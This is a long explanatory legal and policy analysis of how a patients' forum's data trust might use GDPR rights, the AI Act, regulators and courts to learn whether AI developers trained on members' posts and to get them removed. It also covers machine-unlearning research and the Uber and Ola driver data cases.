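Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that data subjects' rights do not reach into a language model itself. A language model stores statistical relationships between tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and in the authority's view nothing in them relates to a particular person. The authority also argued that output matching the training text does not prove that the model stored that text, because the match may have occurred by chance. On this view, the GDPR covers the training corpus, users' prompts and the model's replies, but storing a model is not processing personal data, and unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

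Five months later, the European Data Protection Board rejected any such general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. It regards a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about individuals in the training corpus, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer has to consider the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Whether a model counts as anonymous can therefore differ between models.

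The Board has the better argument. Chance can explain why a model repeats a common phrase, but it is unlikely to explain why a model completes a long passage with one patient's drug, dose and home town. The Hamburg authority's point about fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to a compressed file, which contains no readable sentences even though a program can restore them. Still, the two views may often lead to the same result. It may be impossible to recover a post that appeared once in 15 trillion tokens, and the model could then be anonymous with respect to the post's author.

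Two courts ruled on a similar question in copyright cases in November 2025. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, which users could obtain almost word for word with simple prompts. The High Court in London ruled that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance decisions and neither applied the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the Board's.

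If the Hamburg authority is right, bluekettle72 can get a copy of her posts from the corpus and nothing from the model. If the Board is right, her right of access extends in principle to anything about her in the weights, but that may be of little use to her. She couldn't make sense of billions of numbers, and the developer could argue under Article 11 that it can't identify her in them. At best, she would probably receive a statement about whether tests had extracted any of her posts from the model.

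The disagreement matters more for erasure. On the Hamburg view, the developer could delete the stored posts and filter the model's replies, but on the Board's view a filter leaves the data in the model. Where a member has a valid ground for erasure, the developer might then have to retrain the model or try "unlearning", which means adjusting the weights to remove the influence of particular text. Retraining costs far more than any one member's posts are worth to a developer, so the developer would strongly resist an order to retrain.

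In practice, developers prefer filters. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. The Board's opinion mentions the more constructive option of letting people report memorised text with the prompts that produce it. A trust could collect such reports from its members and test them before sending them on.

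### When does a request become abusive?

Developers faced with thousands of access requests might call them abusive. The Court of Justice considered this defence in *Brillen Rottler*, decided on 19 March 2026. A man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and made an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, and he claimed €1,000, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The optician argued that he habitually provoked infringements so that he could sue. A local court in Arnsberg asked the Court of Justice whether even a first request could be "excessive", one of the GDPR's grounds for refusing a request.

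The Court of Justice ruled that a company can refuse even a first access request as excessive if it proves abusive intent. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive?* explains that intent matters more than the number of requests, and that the relevant circumstances include the person's conduct and the time between giving the data and asking for it. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* adds that a company can also point to public reports of serial requests followed by damages claims. But the court set a strict threshold, and datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* predicts that companies will find it hard to meet. The court also ruled that breaching the right of access can itself give rise to damages, as E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* points out. A developer that wrongly refused 100,000 requests would therefore risk having to pay damages, although each member would still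 have to prove that the refusal harmed her.

A patient who has posted for fifteen years and wants to know whether a developer took her posts is in a very different position from the newsletter subscriber. The GDPR's preamble describes the right of access as a way for people to check that processing is lawful. The requests would also be made on behalf of 100,000 different people, even if one trustee sent them all. However, the judgment gives developers a reason to read what the trustees publish, because a campaign page that promised to overwhelm a company with paperwork would be useful evidence of abuse.

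### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would go further than *Brillen Rottler*. It would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request is excessive. The proposed preamble also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

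The member states were unhappy with this purpose test. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, replaces it with a test of whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, which is close to the court's ruling. The member states revised the draft again before settling their position on 21 October, so the wording on access may have changed.

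The member states changed their minds more sharply about AI training. The Commission had proposed a new Article 88c, which would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests. In April the member states opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September a similar provision was back as Article 88bis in a leaked Irish draft. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, which represents Europe's teaching unions, urged governments to reject it, but they approved it in October.

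| | Commission, November 2025 | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an access request | The person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data | The controller can demonstrate abusive intention (June draft) |
| AI training as a legitimate interest | Yes, under Article 88c | Yes, under Article 88bis (October) |
| Objecting to AI training | An unconditional right | The ordinary right in Article 21 (October) |
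| Sensitive data left in a corpus or model | Remove it, or shield it if removal takes disproportionate effort | Erase it promptly, or shield it if erasure is impossible or takes *manifestly* disproportionate effort (June draft) |

For a trust, the row on objections may matter most. Under the Commission's version, the trustees could object for every member without giving individual reasons. The Council's version only refers to existing rights and duties, as noyb complains in *AI* (2026), so each member would still need her own grounds. The Council's version would be better for a trust that wants information, and the Commission's for one that wants to remove posts from the next training run.

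The row on sensitive data also matters for a patients' forum. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and the package would add an exception for data that ends up in a corpus or model incidentally. A developer would have to try to keep such data out, for example by filtering it during collection. Copying an entire website about illness seems unlikely to count as incidental.

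The developer would have to erase the data once it identified them, and a trust could help identify them by sending a list of posts. If removing the posts from a model meant re-engineering it, however, the developer could instead keep them from appearing in outputs. The June draft's preamble refers to sensitive data "memorised in the AI system or AI model", which would be hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's view.

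The Council decided to keep the current definition of personal data, but this has not quite settled the status of nicknames. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, notes that the Council's position contains new rules on pseudonymisation meant to make AI training easier. Under the June draft, replacing names with codes could in some circumstances mean that a recipient no longer holds data about an identifiable person. Developers would probably argue that the same applies to a nickname such as "bluekettle72". That argument should fail in most cases, because a nickname someone chose for herself is not a safeguard applied by a controller, and her posts may mention her town, job and diagnosis anyway.

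#### The arguments over the package

There is a respectable case for both changes. Some people do use access requests to extract money, and a small company may find it cheaper to pay them than to fight. Developers training models now have to balance their interests against those of millions of strangers, under regulators who have disagreed even about whether a model contains personal data. Supporters say the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, Rijo reports. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, warns that failing to adjust the GDPR could significantly affect the AI sector. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* objected that the Council was retreating from simplification. Even the EU's data protection authorities supported the AI provision if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe.

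noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls the Council's version "digital expropriation", and the group believes that it would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. This is probably an overstatement. Rudl reports that the legal basis would still be Article 6, with a right to object, and the June draft's preamble kept the requirement to weigh people's interests against the developer's. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, by a network of European digital rights groups, makes a more careful criticism of the Commission's text. EDRi accepts that legitimate interest can justify training in some cases, but fears that a special article would encourage people to presume that it always does. If so, trustees would find it harder to win erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful.

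EDRi also doubts that the right to object would work, because people would have to object without knowing whether a developer had their data. This is a good reason to protect the right of access, since a member who knows which posts a developer holds can write a much better objection. EDRi warns that the Commission's access test would weaken collective oversight as well as individual requests. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a European Trade Union Institute study reaches a similar conclusion about employees' data rights. The criticism of the access test is stronger than the criticism of the AI provision, because *Brillen Rottler* already allows companies to refuse abusive requests and the Commission's test would mainly add cases in which nobody can prove abuse.

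None of this will become law soon. EU leaders had asked for a deal before the end of 2026, but Rudl reported in October that the Parliament was due to agree its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can start only after that. Svenskt Näringsliv reported in early December that the Parliament had paused its negotiations, so the February date may slip. The existing rules will therefore govern any requests the forum's trustees send in the next few months.

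### What a purpose test would do to a trust's requests

If the Commission's wording survived, whether developers had to comply with a trust's mass requests would depend heavily on why the trust had sent them. Checking whether a developer used members' posts and honoured their deletion requests is plainly a data protection purpose. Collecting evidence for a lawsuit is less clearly one. In 2023 the Court of Justice let a patient demand her records from her dentist without giving a reason, even though she wanted them for a malpractice claim. Under the Commission's test, a controller might refuse a similar request. The trustees could answer that suing over misuse of data is a way of protecting it, but they would first have to argue this with every developer that objected.

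Bargaining is the riskiest purpose for an access request. The preambles of both the Commission's proposal and the June draft give as an example of abuse making a request and offering to withdraw it in return for a benefit. A trust that offered to drop 100,000 access requests if the developer let in the trust's auditor would fit this description fairly well, even though the members would gain no money. The trustees could still negotiate for an audit, but they should never use pending requests as leverage.

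It is also unclear whose purpose would count. Both texts refer to the data subject, and the forum's members will have joined for different reasons, including anger at AI companies and the hope of payment. A developer could hardly investigate 100,000 people's motives, so it would challenge the trustees' motives instead, citing their deed, website and interviews. One careless remark by a trustee could then give the developer an argument against every request. This is another reason to keep any body that sells licences to members' posts separate from the one that sends requests.

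The June draft's focus on intention would be safer for the trust, though not entirely safe. Its preamble gives as another example of abuse sending excessive numbers of identical or very similar requests solely to harm the controller. A trust's requests would be nearly identical by design. If a developer spent fifteen minutes on each, 100,000 of them would take 25,000 hours, or about fifteen years' work for one employee. The trustees would have a good answer to an accusation of abuse if they had sent a single file of usernames and page addresses that software could match against the corpus in one search.

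Under either version, a developer with grounds to call the requests excessive could charge a reasonable fee instead of refusing them. Even €5 per request would cost the trust €500,000. The trustees might do better to start with requests from a few hundred members whose posts are spread across the forum's fifteen years, and send the rest only if the replies justified it.

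## Can a trust use the powers of regulators and courts?

Regulators and courts can check what a developer tells the forum's members, because they can demand the company's records and punish false answers. A trust can sometimes prompt them to use these powers, but it will usually learn much less than they do. Before asking anyone to investigate, the trustees would read what the developer has already had to publish.

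### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a developer to name the top 10% of the websites it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can name fewer. Developers do not have to publish the exact mix of sources or list individual works.

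If the developer crawled the whole forum itself, the forum should be on that list. Its posts make up one token in 7,500 of the corpus, so it ranks among the top 7,500 websites by amount of text, and a large crawl covers millions. But if the posts came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the developer might only have to name the archive.

The Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a website missing from the list. The recommendation is voluntary and mainly meant for copyright holders. If members had assigned the trustees the rights in their longer posts, the trustees could ask as copyright holders, and would only need to send a letter.

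Developers have disclosed much less than the template asks for. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by early August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). None named the websites that the developer had crawled. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions. If they named the version, the trustees could look up the forum's pages in the index that Common Crawl publishes for it.

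The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and includes another 46 models that the lab thinks should have one. The lab gave a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it has assessed. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, two much smaller developers, received an A+. They train on openly available data and have less to hide, but their summaries show that developers can fill in the template properly. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the Commission may be more lenient.

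California's AB 2013 has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that OpenAI's statement refers to publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A forum member could not tell from this statement whether OpenAI had her posts.

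Orr argues that even detailed lists would do little for accountability, because they would not include the developer's reasons for choosing its data. This is a fair criticism of the laws as a way of governing AI, but it matters less to the forum's members. They mostly want to know whether their posts are in the corpus, which they could learn from a detailed list.

#### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that its training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claims that the law violates its right to free speech. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely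 to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming trade secrecy over personal data it got from other people. xAI's argument has some merit, since a list of well-chosen sources can be valuable even if each source is public, but it is much weaker against a law that requires only a high-level summary. If xAI wins anyway, developers will probably use the same argument against any deeper inspection.

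AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* warns companies that they could face private lawsuits. But anyone suing under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and few of the forum's members could show such a loss.

### Data protection regulators

Article 58 GDPR lets a national regulator audit a developer, enter its premises, and obtain all the personal data and other information it needs. This covers most of the access an auditor would want. A regulator could search the stored corpus for the forum's posts, compare the results with the training logs, and question the engineers.

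Any member can complain to a regulator, or mandate a non-profit that meets the conditions of Article 80(1) to complain for her. Some countries also let such a non-profit complain without a mandate. If the developer has its main European office in Ireland, as several large ones do, Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead the investigation.

The trustees could complain for many members at once. A regulator can refuse excessive complaints, but in January 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive and that the regulator must show abusive intention. The case concerned an Austrian who had sent 77 complaints in about twenty months. But one complaint with good evidence from fifty members would probably achieve more than thousands of identical ones. A regulator has to investigate only "to the extent appropriate", and an overworked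 one might write to the developer and accept its reply.

The regulator must tell the complainant how the case is progressing and how it ends. It does not have to show her the evidence, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. Whether she can see the file depends on national law, but a new EU regulation will change this for cross-border cases. A complainant who would be adversely affected by the outcome will be able to see the administrative file, including the evidence gathered, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Cross-Border Processing Complaints*. Confidential material will still be protected. The new rules cover investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.

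Oddly, the trustees could have less claim to see the evidence if the regulator upheld the complaint than if it planned to reject it, since they could ask for the file to argue against a rejection.

Regulators can act quickly when they choose to. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court because X was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend the use of those posts, and a month later it made the commitment permanent. Many of the people who had written the posts wanted this, but the case ended without anyone showing them which of their posts X had used.

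### The AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has even more explicit powers. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate a model under Article 92. The Commission's rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Office ask for the source code, the weights and any access that the developer's employees have. The Office can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. This is useful because a developer that knew what they had looked at could prepare its answers.

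The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. The trust's auditor could apply to become one, but would then work for the Commission and could not report to the trustees.

The greater difficulty is that the AI Office investigates breaches of the AI Act, and using someone's posts unlawfully is mainly a matter for the GDPR. The explanatory notice on summaries rules out checks on whether a developer used specific content. An official could therefore find a developer's summary complete without checking whether the developer had used the forum's posts.

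A trust also can't formally complain to the AI Office about a poor summary. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. Only a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on a model, can complain about those breaches, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

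The trustees could probably get around this by becoming a downstream provider, for example by offering members a forum search assistant that runs on the developer's model. They could then complain about the developer's summary, and the Commission would have to hear them before dropping any proceedings it had opened. However, they would also become the developer's customer, which is awkward for a body meant to investigate it.

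Under these rules, even a successful complainant has no right to see the file. Only the accused developer has that right, and the Commission shows unredacted documents only to a confidentiality ring, a named group of outside lawyers and experts who may not share the contents, even with the developer. In October 2026 the Commission proposed procedures for its new powers over certain AI systems. Under these too, companies would see confidential evidence only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

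Someone inside the company could do more. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the AI Office's anonymous channel for people who work with developers. An engineer who knew that the published summary was false could report it there without involving the trust.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Given those priorities, the Office is unlikely to spend much time on a patients' forum soon.

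### Representative actions in the EU

A court can order a developer to give evidence to the people suing it, which regulators seldom do. In the EU, the main law for group claims is the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. It lets approved non-profits, called qualified entities, sue companies whose breaches of certain EU laws harm consumers. These entities can seek an order to stop the breach, compensation, or both. The laws covered include the GDPR and the AI Act, so a qualified entity might be able to sue over a missing training summary.

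To bring cases in other member states, an entity must have spent at least a year publicly protecting consumers' interests. A new trust would not qualify at first and would need a partner that does, such as noyb, which gained approval in Ireland and Austria in 2024.

Article 18 of the Directive deals with evidence. A qualified entity must first present the evidence reasonably available to it and indicate what further evidence the defendant or someone else holds. The court can then order disclosure under its national rules, subject to confidentiality and proportionality. The forum's trustees could start with three kinds of evidence:

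- the developer's replies to members' access requests;
- entries for the forum's pages in Common Crawl's index;
- long passages from members' posts that the model reproduces.

No single piece of evidence has to prove the whole case. A passage reproduced by the model might persuade a judge that the developer should search its corpus, and the search could then show what else the corpus contains.

The choice of country matters because the Directive leaves the details to national law. German courts fairly rarely order companies to produce documents. Irish courts allow broader disclosure, which is another reason to set up the trust in Ireland. But Ireland generally does not let investors fund such cases for a share of the proceeds, and it limits the fee for joining a case to €25. If every member of the forum paid this, the trustees would have €2.5 million.

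European courts will not necessarily side with people who object to AI training on their posts. In May 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, finding in a summary assessment that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Such urgent proceedings are also a poor way to get evidence, because the court decides before anyone has had time to inspect the training data.

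Compensation would probably be modest. In November 2024, in a case about telephone numbers scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can be harm in itself, and suggested about €100 per person. At that rate, the forum's members would receive €10 million in total, but the developer would argue that people who post on a public website have already given up control of what they wrote.

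### Group claims in England after *Lloyd v Google*

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court made large claims of this kind much harder in England. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user, without assessing their individual circumstances. His side suggested £750 each, which would have come to about £3 billion.

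The court ruled unanimously against him. Under the data protection law of the time, a person could claim compensation only for financial loss or distress, so one person could not claim damages for everybody without evidence of what had happened to each user. The UK GDPR has since replaced that law and is worded differently, but individual harm would still be hard to prove for 100,000 people.

Lord Leggatt, who gave the judgment, left open a more useful route, in which a representative asks the court to declare that the company broke the law and individuals then claim damages separately. Commercial funders dislike this because a declaration brings in no money. It might suit a trust well, since its members want to know what happened, and in English litigation a company usually has to disclose relevant documents that damage its own case. If the trust lost, though, it would probably have to pay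 much of the developer's legal bill.

The members would also need the same interest in the claim. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of the Royal Free Hospital's patients over the records DeepMind had received, because the patients' situations differed too much, partly because some might have made their treatment public themselves. The forum's members have all written publicly about their health, some anonymously and some in ways that friends would recognise, so a claim for all of them could fail for similar reasons. A claim limited to members who had sent deletion requests might be more successful.

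### Discovery in the United States

American courts probably offer the best chance of examining a training corpus. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the case. In 2024, experts for the New York Times and the Daily News spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data for the newspapers' articles, under strict security conditions. This search was quite close to the audit the forum's trustees want.

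The trustees would first need a claim that survives a motion to dismiss. Privacy claims over public posts are difficult in the United States, so copyright in members' longer posts would be a better basis. For American works, the owner has to register the copyright before suing, which would be tedious for thousands of posts. The trustees could also only seek evidence relevant to their claim, so a court that let experts search for copied posts might not let them examine how the developer had handled deletion requests.

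An American statute, section 1782, might help a trust that sues outside the United States. It lets federal courts order people or companies in their district to provide evidence for foreign proceedings. In *Intel v AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that someone who has only complained to a foreign regulator can also apply. AMD had complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel and wanted documents for the case. However, the judge can refuse, and the lower court denied AMD's request when the case returned to it. A trust with a pending complaint in Dublin could apply for a Californian developer's records, but it might not get them.

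### Access for researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. This access probably would not help a trust find out what happened to the posts of one forum's members, because researchers can use it only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections, and the measures that platforms take against those risks.

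The researchers must also belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. Most importantly, the law covers designated platforms, and a company that only develops models does not run one. Google develops models and runs designated platforms, but its duty concerns data about the platforms' risks, and it could argue that this excludes a corpus scraped from other websites. A university studying health data in search results might persuade a regulator that the corpus is covered, but its researchers would still have to answer their own approved question rather than the trustees'.

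### What can regulators and courts order?

If an investigation shows that the developer misused members' posts, a data protection regulator can order the developer to erase them or stop processing them, and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2023 the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a regulator might order a developer to delete a model.

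The AI Office has different remedies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for a defective summary. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that, according to a Commission spokesman, the Office can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a question about incidents with AI agents, and the Commission is very unlikely to recall a model because of an incomplete list of websites.

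The best precedents for deleting models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them, and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

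The forum's complaint about deletion requests resembles the FTC's case against Everalbum, which had broken a promise. The trustees could not start an FTC case themselves, but anyone can send the agency a report. Since most of the members never had a relationship with the developer, the trustees would need to find something it had promised those members. A statement on the developer's website that it honours deletion requests might be enough, if the trustees could show that it does not.

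Everalbum's customers, though, supplied much of the data for its models, whereas the forum supplied at most 0.013% of the developer's corpus. A regulator has to act proportionately and would be very reluctant to destroy a model with millions of users over such a small part of its training data. It would be more likely to order the developer to delete the stored posts, filter the model's replies and leave the forum out of the next training run. Since developers replace their models often, this last requirement could have a large effect within a year or two. It would have less effect if the developer trained the next model on the old one's replies.

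### Why is it hard to remove one group's data from a model?

Training mixes the effects of bluekettle72's posts into the model's weights with those of everything else, so nobody can subtract them. The certain way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without the posts.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to do this with less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a post, the developer retrains only the model trained on that post. This could work well for a forum whose posts were all in one part. But a model trained on a small part of the data is usually worse, and much of the quality of large language models comes from training a single model on all the data.

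Most researchers therefore look for ways to adjust a finished model. They typically train it to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. The model may then stop repeating the unwanted text but still retain what it learned from it.

Several experiments have measured the difference:

- *Leftover traces.* In *MUSE* (2024), Shi and colleagues tried eight methods on models with 7 billion weights, removing news articles or Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced copying, but only one avoided leaving strong statistical evidence that the text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to damage the model and coped badly with repeated requests.
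- *Recovery by rounding.* Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when someone rounds an unlearned model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. On average, methods designed to preserve the model's abilities left 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.
- *Recovery by retraining.* Deeb and Roger retaught models some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten and tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

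The leftover traces are a particular concern for patients. If a model is unusually bad at predicting a certain post, someone with a copy of the post could guess that the developer removed it from the model because its author asked.

More recent work is more encouraging, but the process still takes a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model to train a partly scrambled copy of itself, which learned the useful behaviour without most of the unwanted knowledge. On small models and artificial tasks, this worked as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing power. Saving 20–40% of the computing power would not make a developer much more willing to do this for one forum.

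These experiments also removed far less text than the forum's 2 billion tokens. The books and articles in *MUSE* came to a few million tokens at most. If a developer offers to make its model unlearn the posts, the trustees should insist on independent tests afterwards, including tests of a rounded copy of the model. Most members would benefit more from having their posts left out of the next model than from unlearning.

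### Which route gives the trustees what?

The routes differ most in whether anyone working for the trust would see the evidence.

| Route | Who may start it | What it can bring to light | Who sees it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries | Nobody needs to | Broad types of source, and in the EU the main websites if the developer complies | Everyone | EU fines for a missing or poor summary |
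| GDPR complaint | A member, or a qualifying non-profit with her mandate | The corpus, logs and premises | The regulator; the complainant learns the outcome and sometimes sees the file | Erasure, a halt to processing, a fine |
| AI Office investigation | The Commission; a downstream provider can complain | Documents, code and weights | Officials and their experts; the developer can see the file | Corrections, a fine, in extreme cases withdrawal |
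| EU representative action | A qualified entity | Evidence that the court orders the developer to disclose | The parties, within limits set by the court | An order to stop, compensation |
| English representative claim | A member with the same interest as the others | Documents relevant to the claim | The parties, within limits set by the court | A declaration; damages need individual proof |
| US lawsuit | Someone with a valid claim, such as a copyright owner | Possibly the corpus itself | Usually outside lawyers and experts | Damages, a court order |
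| FTC investigation | The FTC; anyone can send a report | Records that the FTC demands | FTC staff | Deletion of data and models |
| Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Platform data about systemic risks | The researchers, who publish their findings | None directly |

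## What has happened when people pooled their data rights in practice?

Since 2020, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have sent joint access requests, sued both companies and complained to a regulator. In September 2026 a foundation acting for them started a class action against Uber that includes a claim about AI training. No other group seems to have taken pooled data rights as far. The drivers have won explanations and penalty payments, and a regulator has fined Uber more than €1.1 billion. But no court has let anyone acting for the drivers inspect Uber's code or training data.

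### A data trust for drivers

James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded the non-profit Worker Info Exchange and co-founded the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU). In an appeal to drivers, *Do you work for Uber or UberEats and live in the UK*, the union said that when drivers asked for their data one at a time, Uber delayed and then gave them incomplete files. Worker Info Exchange and an Amsterdam law firm would therefore arrange one large request for many drivers. Each driver would get the data directly from Uber and could later choose whether to put it into a data trust, which would use it to strengthen drivers' bargaining power.

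Drivers could therefore join the request without committing their data to anyone, but the trust would only hold data from drivers who made the effort to pass it on.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2021

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases brought by drivers, two against Uber and one against Ola. The drivers came from the UK and Portugal, but both companies controlled their data from the Netherlands.

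Uber and Ola both argued that the drivers were abusing their rights. Ola complained that the drivers wanted their data for an improper purpose, "namely to set up a data trust" and improve their legal position, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Uber made a similar complaint about a planned database of drivers' data. The court rejected both arguments. It held that people do not have to give a reason for an access request, and that the drivers did not abuse the right by also wanting evidence for lawsuits or clarity about their employment status. But the court did not rule out that a request could be an abuse in other circumstances, as SCC Online's *Uber required to provide access to the individual ratings of applicants* notes.

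The court decided that planning a data trust does not make an access request abusive. It did not decide whether a trustee could hold drivers' rights, or what a trust could do with their data. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* therefore overstates the ruling when it says the court confirmed the right of unions and others to establish a data trust.

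The drivers did less well on the data itself. The court refused most of their requests, either because they were too vague or because disclosure would have harmed passengers' privacy. It ordered the companies to hand over:

- the rating for each trip, without the passenger's identity (Uber had previously given drivers only an average over their last 500 trips);
- the data behind Uber's decision to dismiss two drivers for alleged fraud;
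- Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile" for each driver who sued;
- the personal data used in Guardian, Ola's system for spotting irregular trips.

Uber could blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers. Worker Info Exchange objected that drivers would then struggle to check their fares. The forum's members could have the same difficulty if a developer blacked out other people's words in a discussion, since a reply such as "yes, but only at night" means little without the question.

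The drivers also wanted to know how the algorithms worked. The GDPR requires an explanation only for significant decisions that software makes alone. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, describe how differently the court applied this test to three systems:

1. Ola's software deducted money from drivers when it classed a trip as invalid. The court found that this affected them significantly, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and the part each played. Gellert and his co-authors believe that no European court had ordered such an explanation before.
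2. Uber's software matched drivers with passengers. The court held that the drivers had not shown a significant effect, so Uber did not have to explain it.
3. Uber's software flagged drivers for possible fraud. Uber told the court that a team of employees then decided whether to dismiss them. The drivers did not contest this, and Dutch courts treat an uncontested statement as proven.

The third result shows how much can depend on whether outsiders challenge a company's account of its own systems. The drivers could not know what happened inside Uber's fraud team, but they lost the right to an explanation because they did not challenge Uber's description of it.

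### The appeal and the penalty

The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour on 4 April 2023. The court found that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). It also ordered Uber and Ola to give drivers information about automated decisions on work allocation and fares, as Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* reports. Before the ruling, Uber had answered a request for more information with a PDF that described the data only in general terms, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

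The court refused to let the companies use trade secrets as a reason to withhold what drivers needed to understand the decisions. It also rejected the companies' argument that explaining fraud allegations would weaken their security, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. This second finding is useful to a trust because developers will raise security objections to an audit. However, the drivers wanted an explanation of decisions about themselves, which is much less risky to give than access to a company's systems. A court that rejected a security argument against a few pages of explanation could easily accept one against a full corpus search.

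Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, points out that workers still found it hard to see enough of a platform's data processing to know what to ask for. This makes access rights hard to use, because a court may refuse a vague request, and a precise one requires knowledge that only the company has.

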